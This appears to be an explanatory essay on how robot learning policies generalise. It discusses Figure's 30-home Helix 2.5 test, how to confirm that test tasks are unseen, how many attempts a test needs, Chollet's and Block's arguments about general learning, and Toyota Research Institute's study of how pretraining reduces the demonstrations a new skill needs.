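Ignoring the instruction is a predictable result of the training data. If every recording of a certain scene shows the same task, the network can identify the task from the picture alone, and training gives it no reason to use the words. Ai and colleagues describe this problem in their own data and built two tests to expose it. Their recordings of clearing a table always showed rubbish going into the bin and dishes into a tub, so in the first test they asked the robot to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. In the second, they asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when they had only recorded food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did significantly better on both tests than earlier models.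 This is some evidence that models ignore instructions because of how engineers train them, and that engineers can reduce the problem.

The zero scores from 2025 show that a policy can score 95% on the standard LIBERO benchmark and still barely generalise to new positions, but they don't establish a limit on robot learning. Later benchmarks, such as *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), measure how much each policy's score changes when the tasks are altered. A policy that drops from 95% to 60% is more affected by the changes than one that drops from 65% to 60%, even though both end at the same score.

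### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Generalisation to new places matters more than other kinds for selling household robots, because a maker can't collect data in every customer's home. Figure's *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, published in September 2026, describes a test of the company's humanoid robot in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot tidied toys, folded towels and made beds.

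The scoring was strict. Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the robot got no credit for partial completion, and that an attempt failed as soon as a person had to step in for safety. Figure used one fixed version of the policy for each behaviour and made no adjustments for individual homes. GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), another Chinese report, gives the results:

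| Behaviour | Required for success | Successes in 140 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows, duvet and coverage all as specified | 94 (67%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |
| Total | | 237 of 420 (56%) |

All-or-nothing scoring gives lower figures than scoring each item separately would. If every towel had the same independent chance of success, a 62% success rate for four towels would mean about 89% for each towel. On the same assumption, a 40% rate for 14 toys would mean about 94% for each toy.

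"Zero-shot" in Figure's title means that the homes and objects were new to the robot. Figure had already trained it on each of the three behaviours, with separate data recorded elsewhere. The test shows generalisation to new places, objects and positions, which are visual and behavioural changes in Gao and colleagues' terms. The robot didn't have to understand a new instruction, make an entirely new kind of movement or do a new task. The equivalent in the carrot example is putting a different carrot on a different plate in a stranger's kitchen, whereas grating the carrot would be a new task.

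Even so, broad experience of human behaviour accounted for most of Helix 2.5's success in unfamiliar homes. The policy was first pretrained on Index, which Figure describes in *Introducing Index* as a collection of physical data gathered directly from people. A policy with the same design and task data, but without this pretraining, succeeded in only about 9% of attempts.

Helix 2.5 may also learn from less data than its predecessor, Helix 02. ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that it needed half as much task data to reach the same success rate, and did so in 30 unfamiliar homes, whereas Helix 02 had been trained and tested at a single site. But the two models differ in more than their earlier experience. Helix 02 started from a ready-made vision-language model and Helix 2.5 from random weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate what reduced the need for data. Helix 2.5 also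 still needed a dataset for each behaviour.

GeekPark reports that two competitors criticised the result. Tony Zhao, who co-founded the household-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot had failed in nearly half of its attempts. His own company's robot had folded 778 of 785 pieces of laundry, although each attempt involved one item and no basket. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon, went further and took the 56% success rate as proof that imitation learning doesn't generalise. He argued that a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

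Ensslen's definition mixes up reliability and generalisation. A robot that makes the bed 56% of the time both at home and elsewhere is unreliable, but it generalises perfectly to new places because its success rate doesn't drop. One that falls from 99% to 56% has a generalisation problem. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the same policy's success rate in the homes where its task data came from with its success rate in new ones. Zhao's criticism holds in both cases because it concerns whether the robot is useful, and failures matter to a customer whatever their cause.

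### How to know that something is unseen

All of these tests depend on knowing what the training data contains. This is easy to check for LIBERO, because the whole benchmark is public, but close to impossible for a foundation model trained on data from thousands of places.

The size of Index gives an idea of the difficulty. GeekPark reports that it grows by about 35 minutes of recorded human activity every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. Someone watching eight hours a day would need 17 years to get through one day's recordings.

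Tencent Technology reports that Figure used an AI model and human reviewers to confirm that none of the objects in its test appeared in the data for the three behaviours. That check covered the task data, not Index, which is a different and far larger collection. According to ifanr, no tested task made up more than 1.90% of Index. Index therefore does not consist mostly of towel folding, but 1.90% of such a large collection could still include a great deal of it.

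Ai and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with π0.7. Their training data is so broad that they find it hard to quantify how new their test instructions are, so they wrote deliberately unusual ones and tried reversing familiar tasks. They also train new models partly on recordings of older models being tested, which means a test task can become training data for the next model. To prevent this, they left out such recordings for all the tasks they use to test generalisation.

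Another approach is to search the training data for the closest match to what the robot did. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, an August 2026 announcement from Generalist AI about a model that can learn short tasks from one demonstration, describes a policy fine-tuned on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. Given a dustpan instead, the robot scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. To check whether the pretraining data included this behaviour, Generalist AI searched the written descriptions of 1,891,392 scenes in that data and published the nearest ones. The company found that they bore little resemblance to what the robot did, and concluded that "to the best of our knowledge" nobody in the data used a dustpan that way.

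Showing readers the nearest matches in the training data is more convincing than simply calling a task unseen, because they can judge the similarity for themselves. But a search through descriptions may well miss actions that nobody described, such as three seconds of scooping crumbs with a dustpan in a recording labelled "cleaning the kitchen". There is also no agreed point at which a similar scene becomes the same task. Scooping flour with a measuring cup, for example, takes much the same movement as scooping crumbs with a dustpan.

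Researchers can prove that a task is new if the training dataset is small and closed, but a policy trained on so little data is unlikely to succeed at the task. Training on a huge dataset makes success more likely but harder to interpret, because the data may include similar tasks. Researchers can address this by choosing a task in advance and removing every recording that resembles it before training the model. However, this is expensive for the largest models, and the search for similar recordings may miss some. A cheaper precaution is to test with objects made for the purpose after the training data was collected. This guarantees that the object is new, though the training data may still include similar movements.

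### How many attempts are enough

Even a well-designed test can mislead if it has too few attempts. Suppose the carrot robot succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts in a new kitchen. Its true success rate, the share it would achieve over a very large number of attempts, could be well above or below 70%.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. To find its lower end, one looks for the rate *p* at which a robot would get 7 or more successes in 10 attempts only 2.5% of the time:

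120*p*⁷(1 − *p*)³ + 45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰ = 0.025

The four terms are the probabilities of exactly 7, 8, 9 and 10 successes. The solution, about 0.35, is the lower end of the range. The upper end, at which 7 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, is about 0.93. Seven successes in ten attempts are therefore consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

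With 35 successes in 50 attempts, the observed rate is still 70%, but the interval shrinks to about 55 to 82%. That is a little less than half as wide, with five times as many attempts. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it again would take about 200 attempts.

Comparisons between two conditions are even less certain. The robot might succeed 9 times out of 10 in the old kitchen and 6 times out of 10 in the new one even if it is equally reliable in both. If its true success rate were 75% in each kitchen, a difference of three or more successes would still occur in about one comparison in five.

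Gao and colleagues made only five attempts per condition, too few to estimate the success rate in any single condition precisely. Even five successes out of five give a 95% confidence interval from about 48 to 100%. Their averages over many conditions are more reliable, and more attempts per condition would have been hard to run, since their two case studies already took more than 1,600 rollouts on physical robots. Attempts are easier to run in simulation, where Zhou and colleagues made 50 per task. No successes in 50 attempts gives an interval from 0 to about 7%, so the drop from above 90% can't be due to bad luck.

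Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, which gives a confidence interval of about 52 to 61% for its success rate if all the attempts were independent. They probably weren't, because the robot made an average of 14 attempts in each home, and a narrow bedroom or a low sofa would have affected several of them. In the most extreme case, where the robot either always succeeded or always failed in each home, the test would amount to only 30 observations, and success in 17 of the 30 homes would give an interval of about 37 to 75%. The right interval for predicting how the robot would do in a new home lies somewhere between these two, and calculating it would require the results for each home.

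## The argument that separate data for each behaviour shows a lack of general learning

Figure's robot worked in homes it had never seen, but the company had to record separate data for each of its three behaviours. One can hold that the separate data matters more than the unfamiliar homes. On this view, a robot that needs a new dataset for every behaviour has not learned how to learn, even if it can do each thing anywhere. The argument has three premises:

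1. Each new behaviour needs its own dataset with many examples.
2. A general learner would use what it had learned before, so it would need few new examples or none.
3. The behaviours people want from a robot are open-ended, so no list will ever contain them all.

If the first two premises are true, the robot is not a general learner. The third means that its makers can't solve this by completing the list of behaviours. Adding behaviours therefore gives the robot more skills without producing general learning.

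This argument is a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have published all of it as a criticism of skill counts, though several researchers have defended parts of it.

### Who has argued for parts of it

Edward Johns, who directs the Robot Learning Lab at Imperial College London, comes closest to making this argument in *Teaching robots like humans*, an interview with John Koetsier. He says that today's humanoids look like humans, "but they are certainly not learning like humans." With the usual methods, a new task takes hundreds of demonstrations and then a couple of days of training. Johns says that there are infinitely many tasks, and that the owner of a robot with a fixed number of them would soon find it not very useful. The manufacturer would be unlikely to spend another month training it on one more task for one customer.

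Johns objects to how much data each task usually takes, not to the number of tasks. His own laboratory taught a robot 1,000 tasks in a day, with one demonstration each.

In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that human-like robot hands can do one particular task in a video but "do not generalize at all well beyond that task." He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who describes how engineers record an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times and train a network to mimic it. But the essay's main argument is about touch. Human hands are full of sensors, and the recordings used to train humanoids contain almost nothing of what those sensors detect. Brooks, whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, thinks humanoids trained this way won't become dexterous.

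Richard Sutton, who helped develop reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed defend something like the third premise in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from August 2026. Javed says there are infinitely many things to learn, so people who prepare training data will always leave something out. They were talking about AI in general and didn't mention robot skill counts. Their main complaint is that engineers stop a model from learning once they deploy it. A robot that needed only ten demonstrations per behaviour, but could learn nothing after leaving the factory, would still fall short of what they want.

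### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The second premise depends on what a general learner is. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, the experience it needed and how much the tasks demanded beyond that experience. Skill is only the product of intelligence. If an engineer solves a puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program can solve the puzzle without being intelligent.

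According to Chollet, engineers can produce skill without this kind of intelligence in two ways, by programming in the solution or by adding training data. He illustrates the second with a very simple learner, a table that stores situations together with the right action for each. In a new situation, the learner finds the most similar one in the table and performs the stored action. With enough entries, it can perform well on any task for which someone can produce unlimited data, such as a video game. But it only works in situations close to its entries, and adding more entries doesn't change how close they have to be.

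In 2019 Chollet thought that the neural networks of the time were much like this table. He also wrote that later methods might generalise better, but that researchers would have to show this by measuring how efficiently systems learn, since high skill alone would not prove it.

His formula for intelligence, with the notation slightly simplified, is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p* · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

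Here *θ* is the level of skill that counts as success at a task, and *ω* is the value we place on reaching it. The sum runs over all the courses of training that would get the system to that level, and *p* is the probability of each. The other three quantities measure information. Let *S* be the shortest computer program that does the task well enough, and *H*(*S*) its length:

- *P*, for priors, is the share of *S* that the system already contains before training.
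- *E*, for experience, is the relevant new information that the training data offers, added up over all the training steps and divided by *H*(*S*).
- *GD*, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of *S* that is still missing if one has both the untrained system and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

In symbols, with *H*(*S* | *X*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when it gets *X* as an input,

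*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | system at start)] / *H*(*S*)

*GD* = *H*(*S* | system at start, best training solution) / *H*(*S*)

Suppose the shortest program for beating eggs is 1,000 bits long, and three robots learn to beat eggs equally well. The first starts with 200 of those bits, gets 500 from its demonstrations and works out the other 300. The second is slower and has to go through the same demonstrations twice, because it absorbs nothing the first time. The third was pretrained, so it starts with 600 bits and needs only 100 from demonstrations.

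| Robot | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Pretrained | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.43 |

The slow learner gets a lower score for the same skill, which is what critics have in mind when they object to robots that need hundreds of demonstrations. But the pretrained robot, which needs only a fifth of the new information, scores no better than the one trained from scratch, because its pretraining supplied the rest and the formula counts both.

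The pretrained robot is the better learner by the earlier definition of general learning, which counts only the new data. So one can't simply take the second premise from Chollet, because he also counts the earlier learning against the robot. His measure suits someone who wants to know whether the learning method has improved. The definition used here is more relevant to a robot's owner, who has to provide only the new demonstrations.

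Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real robot, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every task. The number of demonstrations is a rough substitute for *E*, as long as the robots start with similar knowledge.

Chollet doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, expresses doubt that efficiency in acquiring skills covers everything we mean by "intelligence", but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. The argument about robots doesn't require more than that, because it is about general learning, which a robot could lack however we define intelligence.

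### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published an experiment in which monkeys became better at learning. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) describes the experiment. A monkey saw two objects, one with food under it. The food stayed with the same object for a few trials, though the object could change sides. Then a new pair replaced them, and the monkey had to learn again which object hid the food.

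On the first trial with a new pair of objects, the monkey could only guess. The result was enough to identify the right object, so the monkey should choose the same one again if it found food and switch if it didn't. The second trial therefore shows how much the monkey learned from a single example. In the first eight problems, the monkeys chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time, barely better than chance. In the last 112 of the 344 problems, they were right more than 90% of the time.

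Harlow called the improvement a learning set, which he defined as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters" (quoted in Thomas, 2012, *Learning set formation and conceptualization*). He wrote that the monkey had "a generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem" rather than 344 separate habits.

The monkeys needed many trials for the early problems and one for the late ones, which is the pattern the second premise leads us to expect from a general learner. If a robot maker listed how many demonstrations its robot needed for each skill, in the order the robot learned them, the numbers could fall in a similar way.

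The 2023 experiments with Diffusion Policy could not have produced a network that gets better at learning new tasks after practising earlier ones, because each task had a new network. This is like giving each problem to a different monkey, so that no monkey ever sees more than one.

Later experiments, which Medin reviews, showed that practice alone isn't enough. Monkeys that had 2,000 trials on the same six problems then did about as well on new problems as monkeys with no training. In another experiment, monkeys that got ten new problems a day learned better afterwards than monkeys that got three new problems and seven familiar ones.

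Yet variety doesn't require many objects. One group of monkeys saw only four objects, but in every combination, so an object with food under it in one problem could have none in the next. Remembering objects from earlier problems therefore didn't help, and these monkeys did very well on new problems straight away. This suggests that a long list of skills may teach a robot less about how to learn than a shorter list it can't master by memorising what to do in each scene.

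The monkeys' ability was also narrow. All 344 problems had the same form, with two objects and one reward. When another researcher gave three monkeys 168 problems about colour and then switched to shape, they went back to guessing on the second trial, though they improved faster than they had with colours. Medin thinks a fairly simple process can explain learning sets. In this account, what the monkey learns about expected rewards carries over to similar objects. If so, learning to learn may require less abstract thought than Harlow's description suggests, and a robot might not need much abstract thought either.

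Specific habits can also persist alongside general ability. In a later study, four monkeys with extensive training on 72 pairs of objects still chose correctly 90% of the time after one to seven months, although Harlow had doubted that his monkeys would remember the old problems. Since an animal can have a library of specific habits and also be a general learner, the existence of a library is no evidence against general learning. Critics have to show that the learner has nothing beyond the library.

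### How many examples, and for what success rate

The first premise is that each behaviour needs many examples, but published figures usually give the number that engineers used, which may be more than the minimum. For instance, engineers used 210 demonstrations of egg beating, but we don't know whether 50 would have worked nearly as well. A team that can easily collect more demonstrations has little reason to find the minimum.

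The number also depends on the required success rate. Harvey (2026), in *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, reports that Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on ten simple tasks after one demonstration of each, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data. Perhaps robots often need a large dataset to become reliable at a behaviour they could already attempt. If so, needing the dataset is not evidence that they started from nothing.

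A critic can answer that a robot that drops four plates in ten can't really clear a table. That is fair, but it changes the premise to the claim that *reliable* behaviour needs many examples, which is often true of people too. A trainee waiter understands on the first day how to carry three plates but may need weeks to do it safely. To tell whether a robot needs many examples because it learns poorly or because the standard is high, one has to fix a success rate and compare how much data different robots need to reach it. Chollet requires the same of any comparison between learners.

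Brooks's point about touch suggests another reason for large datasets. Suppose a robot is learning to screw on lids from video alone, which doesn't show how hard the person pressed or when the thread caught. A very good learner might need hundreds of videos to work out indirectly what a fingertip detects at once, and still get it wrong. In that case, the engineers should improve the sensors, and the amount of data is weak evidence about the learning method.

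These objections weaken the argument that needing large datasets shows poor learning. But the critics are right that a customer can't be expected to record hundreds of demonstrations, whatever the reason for needing them.

### People as a standard of comparison

The second premise owes much of its appeal to the way people learn. Most adults can fold a shirt in a new way after seeing it done once. But they have handled cloth for decades, while the shirt-folding network of 2023 started with random weights. For a fair comparison, Chollet requires that both learners can learn the same tasks, reach the same level of skill and start with similar knowledge. The adult and the network fail at least the last condition.

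This objection defends the robot, but it also supports the premise that a general learner uses earlier learning to reduce the new data it needs. If people need only one example because they have handled cloth for decades, they are doing the same. The critics' question is whether robots can do this once they have comparable experience. Figure's robots get a great deal of indirect experience from Index, the company's collection of recorded human activity, though watching a recording of someone folding a shirt isn't the same as folding it.

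A better objection is that people sometimes need a huge amount of practice despite their experience. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed mentions people who lose proprioception, the sense of where our limbs are. At first they can't walk, and they take two or three years to learn again by watching their feet, although they had been walking all their lives. Nobody would conclude that these people are not general learners. "Few new examples or none" is therefore too strict. The premise should say that a general learner usually needs fewer examples than a beginner would for the same task.

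Human practice and robot demonstrations are also hard to compare. Sutton points out that no animal gets examples of how its muscles should move. A child who hears the word "Paris" has to work out how to move its tongue to say it. Javed adds that if he copied Sutton's mouth movements exactly, he would make a different sound because their bodies differ. A teleoperated demonstration records what the robot's own arms should do at every moment, so in this respect it gives the robot more information than a person gets from watching someone once.

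On the other hand, someone who practises alone takes up none of the teacher's time. A person might see a knot tied once, fail at it thirty times and then get it right. That is one example if we count only the teacher's demonstration, but more than thirty if we include the learner's attempts. The same would be true of a robot that practised by itself through the night after a single demonstration. The robot's owner probably cares about the teacher's time. Under Chollet's measure, the failed attempts count too, as far as they contain relevant information.

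Human learning isn't general in every respect either. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. He concludes that a learner can only be general over some range of tasks. For robots, one would have to name that range, such as housework or assembly, before asking whether a robot learns generally within it.

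### Whether the list of behaviours has an end

The tasks themselves make the third premise easy to accept. Brooks cites Holson's list of 15 challenges that any eight-year-old could manage, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Brooks says it is easy to come up with 15 or 30 more that have little in common with them.

But an endless number of tasks doesn't require an endless number of movements, just as English forms infinitely many sentences from a finite vocabulary. If housework were made up of 50 basic movements, such as grasping, pulling, twisting and wiping, there would be 50⁵ = 312.5 million possible sequences of five. At 100 demonstrations per movement, a company could record a complete library of movements with 5,000 demonstrations, even though nobody could ever list all the tasks.

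Johns's research gives some support to this idea. He told Koetsier that his laboratory divides each task into reaching the object and interacting with it. The robot learns in simulation how to approach all kinds of objects from all kinds of positions. It doesn't have to relearn this for each new task, so the single demonstration mainly has to show the interaction. At the time of the interview, the method worked for tasks such as picking things up and opening drawers, with fairly smooth movements and a precision of about half a centimetre.

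One difficulty with a limited stock of movements is that they have to fit together. A robot that grasps a jar to lift it may hold it in a way that prevents it from twisting off the lid, so it needs more than a list of movements to open the jar. The policies that failed to combine two familiar stove tasks show that joining skills can be a separate problem.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows how large the stock would have to be. Peanut butter sticks, cloth folds over itself and lids jam. If each kind of contact needs its own movement, 50 may be far too few, and the stock might keep growing as long as people invent new materials and tools.

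The premise also matters less for some uses than for others. A factory that wants a robot for 12 operations needs only 12 reliable skills. Chollet himself says that aiming for skill at a single task is sensible if that task is really the goal. The argument applies mainly to companies that promise a robot for any household or any job.

### Pooling the datasets

Even if all three premises are true of today's robots, they don't show that adding behaviours won't produce general learning, because data collected for one behaviour may also serve others. Toyota Research Institute planned from the start to use its data more broadly. In 2023, New Atlas reported that each new task added to a library from which the institute intended to build the first large behaviour model.

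Harlow's monkeys solved separate problems, each with its own pair of objects and trials, and developed the ability to learn by working through all of them with the same brain. Datasets recorded separately could have the same effect if one network trains on them all. In the institute's 2025 study, a pooled model learned new tasks with up to 80% less data, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025).

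A critic could reply that Chollet's table also gets better as one adds entries. A larger pool makes it more likely that a "new" task resembles something in the pool, so the robot will need less data even if it is no better at learning. This is a serious possibility. If it is correct, the savings will be large for tasks close to the pool and disappear for tasks far from it, whereas a robot that had learned to learn should save data on both, though probably not equally. The monkeys that moved from colours to shapes were somewhere in between.

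Johns's doubts about pooling are practical. He told Koetsier that companies don't share their robot data, so they all record much the same things. They would need many robots at work to collect enough data, but few customers will buy robots that can't yet do the work. These problems might make pooling slow and expensive, but they don't show that pooled data can't produce a general learner.

The argument is strongest against the robots of 2023, which used a separate network for every task. Applying it to a single network trained on hundreds of tasks requires evidence that the later tasks took as much data to learn as the earlier ones.

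### A machine that looks up every reply

The argument also assumes that a library differs from a general learner, however large the library gets. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that tests this assumption.

Block argued against the view that anything that can reply sensibly to whatever people say to it is intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one of the two speakers always replies sensibly, and storing the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth.

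Block's machine can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without any intelligence of its own, but only while someone is listening at the other end. A teleoperated robot is like the radio, while a robot that replays stored behaviours is more like Block's machine, because its operators did their work beforehand.

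Block extends the example to robots. A camera can record only a finite number of different pictures, so it can record only a finite number of sequences of pictures in a given time. The same holds for the other senses. In principle, programmers could store the right movement for every possible history of sensations. The robot would then act like a person in every situation by looking up each movement.

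Such a robot would even seem to learn. Its list would include every history in which someone grates a carrot in front of it and then hands it the grater, along with the movements a good learner would make next. No test of learning from one demonstration could show that it wasn't learning. If the library can be as large as one likes, the robot need not differ observably from a general learner. It would differ only in what happens inside it and in what its programmers had to do beforehand.

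The number of combinations rules this out in practice. Block discusses an estimate for his conversation machine. The estimate assumes about 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 such sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He accepts this and replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. Tricks such as storing shared beginnings only once would save memory, but they would only postpone the problem.

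The same problem arises in a kitchen with 20 objects, each of which can be in any of 100 places, if several objects can share a place. That gives 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ arrangements, even if we ignore how the objects are turned, what they contain and the lighting. A million robots recording one arrangement per second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, would have covered about 4 × 10²³ of them, less than a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of the total.

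A real robot that copes with most arrangements of such a kitchen can't be looking them all up. It must be treating many arrangements alike, for example by ignoring everything except the cup and the shelf. Even Chollet's table does this to some extent, since each entry also covers the situations close to it. Real systems therefore lie on a scale from pure lookup to general learning, and a robot's place on it depends on how much it can do with a given amount of data.

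Block considers a similar proposal, that intelligence means replying sensibly without needing a number of steps or entries that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He objects that this definition refers to what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it has given up the view he is attacking, that intelligence can be defined by behaviour alone. Engineers can still use the definition, because they can look at how a robot works and how much data went into it.

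So Block's machine doesn't refute the argument about separate datasets, but it shows why the evidence has to include records of a robot's training as well as the finished robot's behaviour.

### What would count against the argument

Three findings would count against the argument, and experiments can establish or rule out each of them.

- **New behaviours take less data as the robot learns more of them.** Researchers could train one network on 10 tasks and another on 500, then count the demonstrations each needs to reach the same success rate on the same new tasks. If the second network needs far fewer, even for tasks unlike any of the 500, then enlarging the library does produce general learning.
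- **Robots combine trained skills into tasks that nobody taught them.** The open-ended list of tasks would then be much less of a problem, because a limited stock of skills could cover a large part of it. The robot would have to manage the joins between skills without demonstrations of the whole task.
- **One demonstration is enough for a new behaviour.** This would contradict the first premise directly, as long as the robot succeeds often enough to be useful and its earlier training didn't already contain nearly the same task.

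## Whether earlier skills make the next one cheaper to learn

Russ Tedrake of Toyota Research Institute said in August 2025 that as large behaviour models get stronger, they will need fewer and fewer demonstrations for each new skill (Weber, 2025, *Large Behavior Model Enables Humanoid Robot to Multi-Task*). If he is right, learning more and more skills can lead to general learning.

### Three ways to learn 1,000 skills

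Let *c*(*n*) be the number of demonstrations a robot needs to learn its *n*th skill to a fixed success rate, after learning *n* − 1 others. The total for *N* skills is then

*C*(*N*) = *c*(1) + *c*(2) + … + *c*(*N*)

Suppose three robots each learn 1,000 skills. The first needs 50 demonstrations per skill. The second starts with some useful pretraining and needs a quarter as many, or 12.5 per skill on average. The third needs 50 for its first skill and 50/√*n* for its *n*th.

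| Robot | 1st skill | 100th skill | 1,000th skill | Total for 1,000 | Total for 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Discounted | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12,500 | 25,000 |
| Improving | 50 | 5 | 1.6 | about 3,090 | about 4,400 |

The steady robot has a skill library. The discounted robot is harder to classify. It uses earlier learning to save data, which is a modest kind of general learning, but it needs as much data for its thousandth skill as for its first, so the saving doesn't come from its growing list of skills. Only the improving robot gets better at learning by learning, as Harlow's monkeys did.

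A company's records of how many demonstrations it used for each skill aren't enough on their own to establish whether earlier skills made later ones easier to learn. The numbers would also fall if engineers left the easy tasks for last, or if the later skills were near copies of the earlier ones. A fair test gives the same new tasks to at least three networks that differ only in their earlier learning. Comparing one pretrained network with one untrained network can show that pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but not whether that reduction stays fixed or grows as the robot learns more skills.

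Nobody seems to have published a full curve of how much training each new skill takes when a robot learns one after another. Robotics has scaling laws, which are formulas for how performance changes with data, network size or computing power. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that most of them describe how a policy improves before deployment, or how it benefits from extra computation during a single attempt. They don't describe a deployed robot that keeps what it has learned and then faces another task.

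The cost rises steeply with the required success rate. In *The Curse of Precision* (2026), researchers trained policies on three tasks, including inserting a peg, and found that the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations *N*:

failure rate = *a* / *N*ᵇ

If *b* = 0.5, for example, cutting failures from 50% to 10% requires 25 times as many demonstrations. With the same *b*, if pretraining halves the failure rate at every *N*, the pretrained policy needs only a quarter of the data to reach any given success rate, so "half the failures" and "a quarter of the data" would be two ways of reporting the same benefit.

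### The 2025 study of large behaviour models

The most careful published test comes from Toyota Research Institute. The TRI LBM Team used roughly 1,700 hours of pretraining data, about 545 from the institute's own tasks and 1,150 from other laboratories' robots. The team compared each network fine-tuned for a task with a single-task policy, a diffusion policy of the same design trained only on that task's demonstrations.

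An operator who knows which policy is running may unintentionally place objects more helpfully or score a near miss more kindly, so the team ran the real-world comparisons blind and in random order. Before each rollout, the operator matched the scene to a picture of the intended starting position, laid over the live camera image. The team ran 1,800 real rollouts (50 per task for each policy and condition) and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Other staff rechecked about 27% of a larger set of real rollouts and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them.

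The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. Some tasks were in the pretraining data ("seen") and some were not ("unseen"). In simulation, the distribution shift mostly changed how scenes looked, with new lighting, textures and camera positions, for example. The table counts the comparisons in which the fine-tuned policy had a significantly higher success rate than the single-task policy.

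| Tasks | Normal conditions | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Seen, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Seen, real | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Unseen, short, simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unseen, long, simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Unseen, long, real | 2 of 5 | Not tested |

On seen tasks in simulation, pretraining made little difference under normal conditions but much more under distribution shift. A policy trained on only one task may do well as long as the lighting and the table look as they did in training. In each of the two conditions, though, the fine-tuned policies did significantly worse than the single-task policies on one simulated task. On the task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned robot stayed in its starting position throughout 89 of 200 rollouts.

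The long unseen tasks were much harder. In one, the robot had to core an apple, take a knife from its sheath, slice the apple, wipe the knife and put it away. Success rates were low, so the team also scored how many steps the robot completed. By that measure, the fine-tuned policies were significantly better on four of the five real tasks, and on four of the five simulated tasks both with and without distribution shift.

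To measure how much less data the network needed, the team fine-tuned it on only part of the demonstrations for each new task. Over the five long simulated tasks, it needed less than 30% of the data that a single-task policy needed to perform similarly. The team also had a real robot set a breakfast table, a task with 229 demonstrations in the data the team released in April 2026. A policy fine-tuned on 15% of them, or about 34, completed more of the steps than a single-task policy trained on all 229.

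The team sums up the saving as three to five times less data, and adds on its project page that this applies to challenging settings where the policy has to cope with varied surroundings. The breakfast result also measures partial completion. The single-task policy never finished setting the table in 50 rollouts, so the comparison doesn't show how many demonstrations a robot would need to set the table reliably.

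### Did more earlier tasks help more?

A three- to fivefold reduction in data rules out the steady robot, but it fits the discounted robot and perhaps the improving one. The TRI LBM Team's last experiment helps distinguish between those two. The team pretrained more networks on a quarter (about 133), half and all of the institute's 532 tasks. It then fine-tuned each of these, and the network that had also learned from other laboratories' robots, on the same five unseen tasks in simulation and compared the results.

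With 15% of the new tasks' data, performance rose with each increase in pretraining, from none to the full collection, and all the differences were statistically significant. The results did not level off after the first hundred tasks or so, as they would have if any decent amount of pretraining gave the same benefit. This is evidence that learning more skills does make the next one easier to learn.

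Removing tasks from the pretraining also removed hours of recordings, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the number of tasks or the amount of data mattered. The team also measured how well each network did with a fixed amount of new data, but our question is how much new data each network needs.

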